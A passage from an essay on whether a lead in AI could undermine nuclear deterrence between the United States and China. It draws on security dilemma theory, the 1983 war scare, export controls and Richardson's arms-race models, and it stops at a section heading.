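The argument about computing time is the weaker one. Lin points out that it applies to the worst case, which a commander may never meet, and that an approximate answer often takes far less computing. A disarming strike, though, leaves little room for approximate answers. The argument also depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, so better algorithms could undermine it.

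Geist's most convincing point is that a state knows its own submarines and launchers better than its enemy does and can test ways of hiding them, while the enemy has to guess. He therefore expects AI to help the hiding side most. Winter-Levy adds that the hider's AI does not need to be the best in the world, only good enough to leave the attacker unsure.

### The case that arsenals are becoming vulnerable

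The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that nuclear-armed states can no longer be as confident of their ability to retaliate after an attack. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 summary of their work, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. Firing one such warhead at each of 200 silos would have left, on average, 182 intact in 1985 and 20 in 2017. Better sensors are also making mobile weapons easier to find. According to the summary, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War.

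*The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press 2016) also challenges the reasoning behind the auction. In models of nuclear crises, resolve matters more than military strength, but only because the models assume that each side can inflict unbearable damage on the other. A side that expected to suffer far less than its rival could bid higher.

Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had no valid technical basis for extending their conclusion to American submarines. Lieber and Press's case is stronger against a small arsenal like the one China had in 2006, which China has since been expanding. Lieber and Press's *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023) reports that China was on course to double its deliverable warheads from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and that the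 Pentagon expected at least 1,500 by 2035. Fearon expects this kind of response, and Lieber and Press agree that many countries could make their forces much safer given enough time.

Whether a lead in AI could be decisive also depends on whether a strike must destroy every Chinese weapon. Most academic theorists think an attack that destroyed 90 per cent of them would be pointless, since the remainder could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) takes the academic side and finds that superiority offers much less than its supporters claim.

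A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the disagreement easier to see. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, D the damage if it fails and I the fixed cost of trying. An attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)·D) / π

With a fixed cost of 10 and damage of 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,020 when the chance of success is 50 per cent, 122 when it is 90 per cent and 20 when it is 99 per cent. If missile defence cuts the damage to 100, a 90 per cent chance is enough for a prize of 22. Modest improvements could therefore matter a great deal to a leader who puts a finite value on cities, but would matter very little to one who treats losing them as an unlimited loss.

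The same paper claims that an AGI race has no equivalent of the second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. But whether the winner would have that dominance is in dispute. A country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea could still retaliate against a rival with AGI, unless AGI had already made it possible to find the submarines.

### When science moves faster than shipyards

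Fearon's defender needs time to respond, and AI might not leave it enough. If undersea sensing improved ten times faster, as Pruet and colleagues imagine, it would advance faster than any navy could replace its submarines. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), builders formally began the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and the US Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. It is doubtful, according to the same paper, that anyone could modify existing systems quickly enough to cover weaknesses that AI discovered.

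The mismatch is real, but a state that knew how to detect submarines would still need sensors across an ocean. Those take years to build, and other countries would see them going in. Rapid progress would also give submarine designers new ways to stay hidden. Winter-Levy raises a more worrying possibility, that AI could extract much more information from data a state already collects. The rival would see no change and might not know it had become vulnerable.

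Cheaper weapons production could have a similar effect. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the leading country. In his illustration, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, so defence is hopeless, but if the interceptor cost $100,000, defence would be cheap. That would require a hundredfold cut, since a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The example also depends on the rival's costs not falling. If China could use nearly equivalent AI to make its own missiles cheaper, most of the advantage would disappear.

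*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats superintelligence as a threat to the balance of power. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang used to head the data company Scale AI. In an interview with Lawfare, Hendrycks gives the example of an AI-designed missile defence good enough to end mutual assured destruction. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three predict that China and Russia would not stand by if an American "monopoly on power" were close, and they base their proposal for deterrence by sabotage on that prediction. The prediction requires only that Beijing and Moscow think the monopoly might be achievable, whether or not it is.

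### How long a lead lasts

America's four-year atomic monopoly ended sooner than its intelligence officials expected. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for one was 1953. Spies had helped the Soviet Union copy the American plutonium bomb. The United States first tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb design in 1952, and the Soviet Union did so in 1955.

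The nuclear monopoly also brought the Americans limited gains. While it lasted, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948, and its leaders did not think the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, as Winter-Levy notes. By the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and President John F. Kennedy still made a deal to end the crisis.

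Leads in AI have been shorter. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, four months later. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average between 2023 and the start of 2026. Rivals catch up quickly because researchers publish and change jobs, and because a developer can learn a lot from a stronger model's answers.

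This is good evidence against a lasting monopoly on any particular model, but a lag in months can be misleading. If AI improves faster each year, a seven-month gap covers more and more progress. Outsiders also see only the models companies release. And a country that has matched a model may not have the chips to run as many copies of it, which matters if the aim is to automate research. Nobody yet knows whether ten times the computing power would make a country's scientific discoveries come decisively faster, a question Pruet and colleagues raise. They observe that models tend to improve at many things together, so the first developer past one threshold will probably be first past others.

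A lead in AI could be decisive against China or the United States only if its holder invented the necessary weapons, built them in large numbers and learned to trust them before the other side responded. Seven months is nowhere near enough time at the speed countries now build things. It could be enough only if the leader used its AI to lengthen the lead, so Aschenbrenner's claim depends on very rapid improvement.

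### Being first and using it well

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power when they spread through a whole economy. He therefore thinks the race to be first is the wrong thing to watch. The country that gains most has enough trained people to put the technology to work, and it need not be the inventor. Germany was ahead of the United States in much of the chemical industry around 1900, but American industry overtook Britain's because it had spread machine-made, interchangeable parts through so many trades. Japan seemed to be winning in electronics in the 1980s, but the United States stayed ahead, on Ding's account, because it trained more software engineers and used computers more widely.

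Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it, and that a military unable to do so would benefit little from having it. China plans to put AI agents and smart devices into most of its economy by 2030, a strategy that relies on widespread adoption whether or not China leads at the frontier.

But Ding's theory is about economic growth over decades, and it fits the atomic bomb badly. The United States built the bomb in a single secret project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its peak but did not depend on the rest of the economy adopting nuclear technology. Any AI threat to a nuclear deterrent would probably also come from a dedicated project, run by a few laboratories and military commands. Unlike earlier technologies, AI agents might also do much of the work of adoption themselves.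 Ding's argument is a good reason to doubt that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world economy, but it gives a government less reason to think its nuclear-armed submarines are safe.

### Star Wars and Reykjavik

In March 1983 Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, spent about $30 billion over the next ten years and never produced a working shield. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least a decade of research to find out whether the proposed beam weapons could work. Soviet scientists had advised their government that it could overwhelm a shield for much less than the Americans would spend building one.

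SDI nevertheless shaped the most ambitious arms talks of the Cold War. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in outline to halve their long-range nuclear forces, then discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine its missile defence work to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused and offered to share the finished shield instead. Gorbachev replied that a country that would not sell the Soviet Union oil equipment or even milking machines was not going to give it a missile shield. The summit ended without an agreement.

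The fear faded fairly quickly. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev released from internal exile that December, called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the Germans went around in 1940, and urged the government to stop delaying other agreements because of it. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from the SDI dispute, and he and Reagan signed a treaty on those missiles in December.

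Soviet physicists could judge lasers and interceptors for themselves because they knew the physics and much of the American debate was public. A government trying to judge a rival's unreleased AI would have much less evidence, so a mistaken fear might last longer. That fear could also change how a state handles its weapons. Horowitz (2026) suggests that when nuclear powers are less sure their forces would survive an attack, they are more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways that allow a crisis to escalate at machine speed.

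Missile defence still has this effect. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Fearon thinks Russian worries about American defences helped persuade Moscow to develop Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. The United States still has no defence that could stop a large Russian missile attack.

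## The security dilemma and the spiral of insecurity

Missile defences that American officials describe as protection against North Korea seem to have helped provoke a new Russian weapon. Political scientists call this kind of problem a security dilemma. One state's steps to make itself safer leave another less safe, and the other state responds in kind. Both can end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack.

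The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups living in anarchy have to worry about attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbours less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". Nobody feels entirely safe, so the competition has no natural end. Herz thought people had faced this problem throughout history, and that the atomic stand-off was only its most extreme form.

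Robert Jervis, who did most to develop the idea, argued that the dilemma is worse between states than between neighbours because what protects one state often threatens another. Window bars protect a house without threatening the people next door. But Britain, as Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, could not keep its shipping lanes open without a navy that could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. The British rightly saw the fleet Germany built before the First World War as a weapon aimed at them, but they tended to forget that their own fleet looked threatening to Germany.

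The dilemma gets worse when leaders assume everyone can see how peaceful they are. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told senators that any country that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty proved that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. Leaders who think like this also assume extra weapons cost them only money, so they see little reason to stop buying them.

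### Opposite advice from the same evidence

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis compared two accounts of how hostility grows. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, lays them out step by step.

In the spiral model, a state punishes or threatens a rival, expecting the rival to behave better. Instead, the rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state decides that it was too lenient and punishes harder, and two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions, expecting the rival to behave better. The rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the rival thinks it is bluffing and goes too far.

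People who accept the spiral model therefore recommend conciliation, and people who accept the deterrence model recommend firmness. Both can usually cite the same facts. If a country doubles its military budget after a rival imposes sanctions, its leaders may be frightened, or they may have already been planning a war and are now hurrying to prepare for it.

Picking the wrong model can be disastrous. Many British leaders in the 1930s believed that the First World War had been an avoidable mistake, so they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances. Historians cannot always settle which model was right. Jervis (1988) observes in *War and Misperception* that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even when all the records are open, and scholars still disagree about what Germany wanted before 1914.

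The MIT handout suggests some ways to choose between firmness and concessions. Firmness is safest when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, because such a state will take any concession as weakness. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, since a strong state is more likely to think that its threats produced them. They are also riskier when they add to the rival's power to take more. By that last test, offering China warnings about AI accidents would be much less risky for the United States than offering it advanced chips.

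### The Stag Hunt with numbers

The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Jervis used the story to show how states can fail to cooperate even when cooperation is everyone's first choice. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure the others will cooperate has no reason to cheat.

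Suppose two states are deciding whether to build a dangerous weapon, and the results are worth the following to the state that is choosing:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only when 4p is more than 2 + p, or p is above two-thirds. A state that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back will therefore arm, although it would much prefer that neither side did.

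Suppose that arming alone is worth 3.5 and being caught out is worth −4. Restraint is then worth 8p − 4 and arming is worth 2 + 1.5p, so p must be above about 92 per cent for restraint to be the better choice. The larger loss on its own would raise the threshold to 86 per cent, and the larger temptation on its own to 80 per cent. Fear of being caught out therefore raises the threshold more than greed does in this example. Jervis also thought that fear of exploitation was the strongest force behind the dilemma.

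The argument over decisive leads therefore directly affects how governments behave. A government that expects the loser of an AI race to be merely poorer is playing something like the first game. If it believes that a rival's lead of a few months could overcome its nuclear deterrent, it is playing the second, and it must be nearly certain that the rival will hold back before it does so itself. Two governments that both believe this will probably race even if each would prefer not to.

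The threshold can also fall. If being caught out were worth 1 instead of 0 in the first game, p would only have to exceed one-half. This is why Jervis recommends that a state make its rival less vulnerable as well as itself. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened silos. Negotiators can also split a large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats once.

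### Greedy states and costly signals

Both players in the Stag Hunt want the stag, but some states want to expand for reasons other than safety. Political scientists call these greedy states. Critics say that greedy states cause most conflicts and that the security dilemma matters little. According to Brown's *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics Between the United States and China*, the political scientist Charles Glaser reviewed the criticisms of the theory in 1997 and found merit only in this one.

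The dilemma remains even when some states are greedy, because a peaceful state often cannot tell whether its rival is one of them. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is greedy and will arm whatever happens, and that a peaceful rival would certainly show restraint. Then p is 70 per cent. A state in the first game restrains itself, though only just, and a state in the second game arms. If the rival was peaceful, the race that follows was unnecessary, and the rival now has good reason to think that its opponent is greedy.

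Andrew Kydd, in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, studied how a peaceful state can escape this trap by sending costly signals. A signal shows that the sender is peaceful only if a greedy state would not send it. Suppose winning the rival's trust is worth 2 to a peaceful state and 5 to a greedy one, which would exploit it. If either kind of state would lose 1 by making a gesture, both would make it, so it proves nothing. Raising the loss to 3 for both is worse, because only the greedy state would then make the gesture. To show that the sender is peaceful, the gesture has to involve a loss of less than 2 for a peaceful state and more than 5 for a greedy one.

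In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union could spare these forces if it meant only to defend itself, but not if it was planning to invade West Germany.

Governments have not yet found a good equivalent for AI. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was sensible, but it required neither leader to give anything up, and a state planning an attack would also have agreed to it.

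### Jervis's four worlds

In the 1978 article Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma depends on two things. One is the offence-defence balance, which he defined partly by whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. If fifty cents is enough, each response can be smaller than the one before and the build-up will stop. If it takes two dollars, the build-up can go on until one side runs out of money. He also asked whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. When striking first is much better, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side planned.

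The other condition, distinguishability, is how easily outsiders can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A line of forts cannot be used to invade, but anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to protect its troops. When the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other, and everyone gets some warning if a state starts to prepare an attack.

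Together the two conditions produce four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't tell offensive from defensive arms | World 1, "doubly dangerous". Peaceful states have to arm like aggressors. The nearest case is Europe before 1914. | World 2. The dilemma exists but is milder, and peaceful states can usually live with each other. This covers most of history. |
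| Outsiders can tell them apart | World 3. Peaceful states can arm without alarming anyone, but aggression may still pay. An example would be two nuclear powers that relied on submarines each could find. | World 4, "doubly stable". An example would be two nuclear powers that relied on submarines neither could find. |

Beliefs about weapons can matter as much as the weapons themselves. In 1914 trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but generals on all sides thought that attacking was much easier than defending, so each wanted to move first. Jervis thinks Europe would have been in World 4 if its leaders had understood the defence's advantage. In the 1950s both superpowers depended on bombers that a surprise attack could have destroyed, and Jervis suspects that the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had realised how much they could gain by striking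 first.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, does not accept that the dilemma varies this much. He argues that great powers are always under it, and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. He is right that states cannot wait for perfect information about one another. But the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 and abolished a class of missiles in 1987, and the timing of these agreements and the weapons they covered are easier to explain if the strength of the dilemma can change.

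### Where AI belongs

AI does not fit into one box, because its effect on the offence-defence balance depends on what people use it for.

The evidence that attackers have an advantage is strongest in cyberspace. In November 2025 Anthropic said that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, although the hackers got into only a few of their targets. The software flaws that Mythos found in 2026 also suggest that attackers have an advantage. But defenders can use the same skills. At the final of the Pentagon's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them.

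Finding a software flaw does not protect anyone until users install the repair, and hospitals and power companies may take months to do so. Attackers need only one computer that nobody has updated. Better AI therefore probably helps attackers first and defenders later, once they have repaired old software. A government that expects this may feel some pressure to use its best tools before its rival repairs the flaws. But the damage from a cyberattack is usually temporary, so a surprise cyberattack is less frightening than a nuclear first strike.

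James Fearon guesses that AI will strengthen the defence in conventional war. The war in Ukraine gives this some support, because cheap drones have made it very hard to mass tanks for an attack without the enemy finding and hitting them. But Jervis's article gives reason to be wary of confident predictions. After the 1973 war in the Middle East, analysts decided that $20,000 missiles had made half-million-dollar tanks obsolete, and closer study soon made them doubt it.

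For nuclear weapons, the defence still has the advantage in Jervis's sense, since neither side can disarm the other. If AI could find submarines, the balance would shift sharply towards attack. Jervis suggested that a peaceful state could show its intentions by giving up research on hunting missile submarines. But he noted that the state would still want to know whether its own submarines were safe, and that navies also hunt submarines for other reasons, such as protecting merchant ships.

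Distinguishability is much lower for AI, because a cluster of chips, unlike a missile silo, has many purposes. In an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that the distinguishability of a technology also depends on which country owns it. Outsiders find it harder to separate civilian from military uses when private companies have to follow the state's wishes and when civilian and military industries are closely connected.

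Kot uses this to explain the history of American export controls. From the 1990s the United States allowed exports of dual-use goods to Chinese civilian customers and blocked those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. That worked only as long as officials could tell civilian customers from military ones. Under Xi, China has deliberately brought its companies, universities and armed forces closer together, and American officials gradually gave up distinguishing them and restricted exports to the whole country.

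The argument is persuasive about American fears, though Kot concedes that a single case cannot establish the general theory. It also applies to Chinese fears of the United States. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A Chinese official who applied Kot's test to the United States would struggle to name a leading American developer that worked only for civilians.

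So AI is mostly in World 2, with cyber operations closer to World 1. Brown, whose sources run only to 2019, concluded that the AI competition was not yet a security dilemma but might become one, partly because attackers seemed likely to gain an advantage in the near term. Since then, attackers' tools have become much better, and military AI is no easier to tell from civilian AI.

### The war scare of 1983

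The early 1980s are the most commonly cited example of a Cold War spiral. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old medium-range missiles with the more accurate SS-20. Moscow regarded this as modernisation, but Western Europeans saw a new threat to their cities. In 1979 NATO decided to put American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe unless the two sides agreed on limits. Soviet planners thought the Pershings could hit Moscow within about ten minutes of launch, although the Americans said the missiles could not reach that far.

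By then the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, had begun to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Under a programme called RYaN, which started in 1981, KGB officers in Western capitals counted the lighted windows in defence ministries at night and watched for unusual blood donation drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent in alarming details because Moscow wanted them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation.

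US-Soviet relations got much worse in 1983. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in March and announced his missile defence programme two weeks later. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Later that month a Soviet satellite system showed five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported it as a false alarm.

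In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a five-day exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It used new message formats and simulated the highest state of alert. The Soviet air force put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general who ran US Air Force intelligence in Europe, noticed the change and advised against raising the American alert in response. Under the spiral model, his advice was correct.

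How close Able Archer brought the two sides to war is still in dispute. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seriously expected an attack. In 1990 a presidential advisory board disagreed, saying that the United States might have put relations on "a hair trigger". More recently the historian Simon Miles, using records from the Soviet side, argued that the exercise never truly alarmed the leadership. The evidence is too thin to show that Able Archer nearly caused a war.

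The missile dispute is better evidence of a spiral, since each side sincerely thought it was responding to the other. Even so, supporters of firmness can point to how it ended. The Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks when the Pershings arrived, but four years later it agreed to eliminate its SS-20s along with the American missiles. Reagan seems to have learned from both models. He kept the missiles in place, but he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them, and in January 1984 he gave a notably friendlier speech.

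### Whether the Cold War was a spiral at all

After the Soviet archives began to open, Jervis (2001) returned to the subject in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* He starts by asking what the records should show if it was. They should show that both governments feared aggression and were willing to accept the status quo, and that fear of exploitation, rather than the disputes themselves, kept them from settling.

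The Americans fit this description fairly well. They had most of what they wanted in 1945 and would gladly have kept the map as it was. The Soviet leaders don't fit it, because they thought history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help. At a summit in Vienna in 1961, Kennedy asked Khrushchev to keep the contest of ideas away from either country's vital interests. Khrushchev answered that nobody could chain an idea, and that conflict was inevitable if Kennedy wanted to confine communism to the countries that already had it. Jervis also doubts that any reasonable American policy could have reassured Stalin, who needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home.

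Jervis therefore concluded that the root of the Cold War was a clash of social systems. This surprised people who knew his earlier work. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that he read the article three or four times before he was sure what it said, then asked Jervis what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not. Jervis later wrote in *Psychology and Security* that he had given different answers to the question over the years.

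In 2001 Jervis did not completely reject the spiral model. By the early 1950s both sides could tolerate the division of Europe, but they took almost another quarter of a century to formalise it, partly because neither understood what the other was afraid of. The nuclear arms race after the mid-1960s also looks like a spiral. Jervis found that leaders on both sides were driven by fear of inferiority, and that neither wanted superiority in order to push the other around. The Soviet army in Eastern Europe was larger than it needed to be and arranged for attack, which frightened the West into building more nuclear weapons.

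He also described something between a spiral and plain aggression, which he called a deep security dilemma. Both sides would settle for safety, but nothing that either could reasonably offer would make the other feel safe. One way this can arise is when both sides seek safety through superiority, because two rivals cannot both be superior. According to Jervis, mutual security became possible only when leaders on both sides gave up the hope of superiority in return for arrangements that denied it to the other.

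His case depends heavily on what might have happened under different policies, and he admits that even complete records might not settle the question. But the way the Cold War ended supports him. Relations between the superpowers improved several times, but the improvement lasted only after Gorbachev stopped treating world politics as a struggle between classes.

### What Washington and Beijing think the other wants

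When the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, the Commerce Department cited concerns about Chinese military supercomputers used to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China". Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, said the controls were not meant to hold back China's economy. Kot quotes a semiconductor expert who said that, five years earlier, he would have called such rules an act of war.

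The Biden administration's 2022 National Security Strategy called China the only competitor with both the intent to reshape the international order and a growing ability to do so. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. In 2025 China's spending on its own chips was growing quickly, which Americans could read as fear of another embargo or as preparation for a war over Taiwan. Each government describes its own policy as defensive and the other's as an attempt to dominate, much as Acheson did in 1949.

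Events in the autumn of 2025 show how hard it is to choose between the models. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by one already on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced wider rare-earth controls, and the day after that Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. Each side presented its move as an answer to the other's, as in a textbook spiral. A one-year truce then suspended both the new American rule and the Chinese controls. Believers in conciliation would say that restraint on one side produced restraint on the other, while believers in firmness would say China learned that threatening the supply of rare earths makes Washington back down.

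The chip dispute looks largely like a spiral. China had been trying to make its own chips for years, but US export controls gave private Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips, a strong reason to help. American officials then treated their progress as another reason for controls. This could happen without either government planning an attack.

Better communication would not resolve the dispute over Taiwan, because China wants to bring the island under its rule and has not ruled out force, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons. If China did plan to invade, concessions on AI chips could help it. But unlike the Soviet Union, China does not try to spread its system by revolution, and it has grown rich by trading with the countries it competes with. The conflict of systems is real but seems narrower than the one Jervis found in the Soviet archives. It is probably strongest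 where Chinese leaders suspect that Americans want to bring down the Communist Party, because no export policy can reassure them about that.

The American goal of AI dominance is the clearest case of a deep security dilemma. Even if officials want dominance purely for defence, China cannot have the same kind of security if the United States achieves it. In his 1976 book, Jervis advised people arguing about a rival to ask what it could do to change their minds. An American who thinks China is only frightened should reconsider if it kept building up its military AI after the chip controls eased, and one who thinks China is bent on domination should reconsider if Beijing gave up something that only an attacker would need.

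## Models of arms races and of technology races

A state that arms out of fear gives its rival a reason to arm too, but some build-ups level off while others keep growing. The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote a pair of equations to work out which would happen.

### Richardson's equations

Let x be one country's yearly spending on arms and y its rival's. Richardson wrote the rate at which x changes as

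dx/dt = ky − ax + g

and the rate at which the rival's spending changes as the mirror image

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The term ky stands for fear. If k is 0.5 and the rival spends $20 billion, this term raises the country's own budget at a rate of $10 billion a year. The term −ax stands for fatigue. The more a government already spends on arms, the more resistance it meets from taxpayers and from ministers who want the money for something else. The term g stands for grievance, the ambitions and resentments that would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons. It can be negative between friendly countries. Richardson let the values differ between the two countries, but identical values make the arithmetic easier.

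Suppose k is 0.5, a is 1 and g is 10 on both sides. When each country spends 10, its spending rises at a rate of 5 − 10 + 10, or 5 a year. When each spends 20, the rate is 10 − 20 + 10, or zero, and the build-up stops. If a scare pushes both up to 30, the rate is −5 and spending falls back toward 20. Without fear (k = 0), each would have settled at 10, so in this example fear doubles spending but does not cause a runaway race.

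Suppose k rises to 1.2 and the other values stay the same. When both countries spend 20, each one's spending rises at a rate of 24 − 20 + 10, or 14 a year, and when both spend 100, it rises at 30 a year. Two countries that start at 20 reach about 140 after five years and 467 after ten. Spending settles at g/(a − k) only if fatigue (a) is greater than fear (k).

Goodwill, represented by a negative g, can reverse the process. If k is still 1.2 but g is −10, two countries that each spend 40 cut their spending to zero in about eight years, while two that each spend 60 race upwards. As in the Stag Hunt, the outcome can depend on where the countries start.

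Richardson's equations fit European military spending between 1909 and 1914 well, but they fit the Cold War less well. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, complained that the Soviet Union kept building weapons whether the United States was building them or cutting back. In Richardson's terms, the Soviet response to American arms (k) was weak and the Soviet grievance term (g) was large. The equations also leave out strategy. Richardson said that they described what people would do "if they did not stop to think", but the superpowers did think strategically in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences.

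Fatigue is probably the term that differs most between an arms race and an AI race. Missiles earn no revenue, but a data centre may, so investors can welcome higher spending as long as they expect a return. If the fatigue coefficient *a* is close to zero, even mild fear of a rival is enough to cause a runaway race. Fatigue should set in sooner in China, where AI revenue covers a much smaller share of the spending.

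### Whether arms races lead to war

Runaway spending does not have to end in war, and many governments have believed that preparing for war is the way to keep the peace. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) tested statistically whether arms races lead to war, using 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute he multiplied the two countries' rates of growth in arms spending, intending the result to be high only if both had been arming fast. By this measure, 28 disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of them became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

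*Arms Races and Escalation* (Diehl 1983), a reply to Wallace's paper with the same main title, questioned both the index and the coding of cases behind the gap of 82 per cent against 4 per cent. The index multiplies the two countries' growth rates, so it can count a one-sided build-up as a race, since 20 per cent times 1 per cent scores higher than 4 per cent times 4 per cent. Wallace had also split the world wars into many separate wars between pairs of countries, which supplied much of his evidence. One of these was the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was already under way.

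After Diehl recoded the cases, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars. That was about twice the rate for other disputes, about 12 per cent, but so few disputes followed a build-up that chance could explain the difference. Almost 77 per cent of the wars followed no build-up, though that proves little, because most disputes of any kind happened without one.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then combined the competing measures of an arms race with the competing lists of disputes. Every combination produced a positive link between arming and war. In one test, 26 per cent of disputes after an arms race became wars (14 of 53), compared with 8 per cent of other disputes (17 of 204). Leaving out the contested cases from the world wars made little difference. Sample also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as peaceful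 were between countries that went to war with each other within five years.

All these studies looked only at disputes, so they miss arms races that prevented disputes. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not. Racing makes some governments more careful, so 20 of the racing pairs get into a serious dispute, compared with 40 of the others. Five disputes in each group become wars. Someone who counted only disputes would find that 25 per cent became wars after a race and 12.5 per cent otherwise, although five of the 100 pairs in each group went to war.

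Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by listing the arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. The link could still be spurious, as Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) had suggested in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, since countries that hate each other both arm and fight. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for this by modelling the outbreak of disputes separately from their escalation, and they still found the link.

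So Wallace's numbers were far too high, but he had the direction right. Rivals that race are more likely to fight, and these studies don't support the idea that racing keeps the peace. But this average may not apply to the United States and China. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that Sample found no extra risk of war in races that involved nuclear build-ups.

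### Races with a finish line

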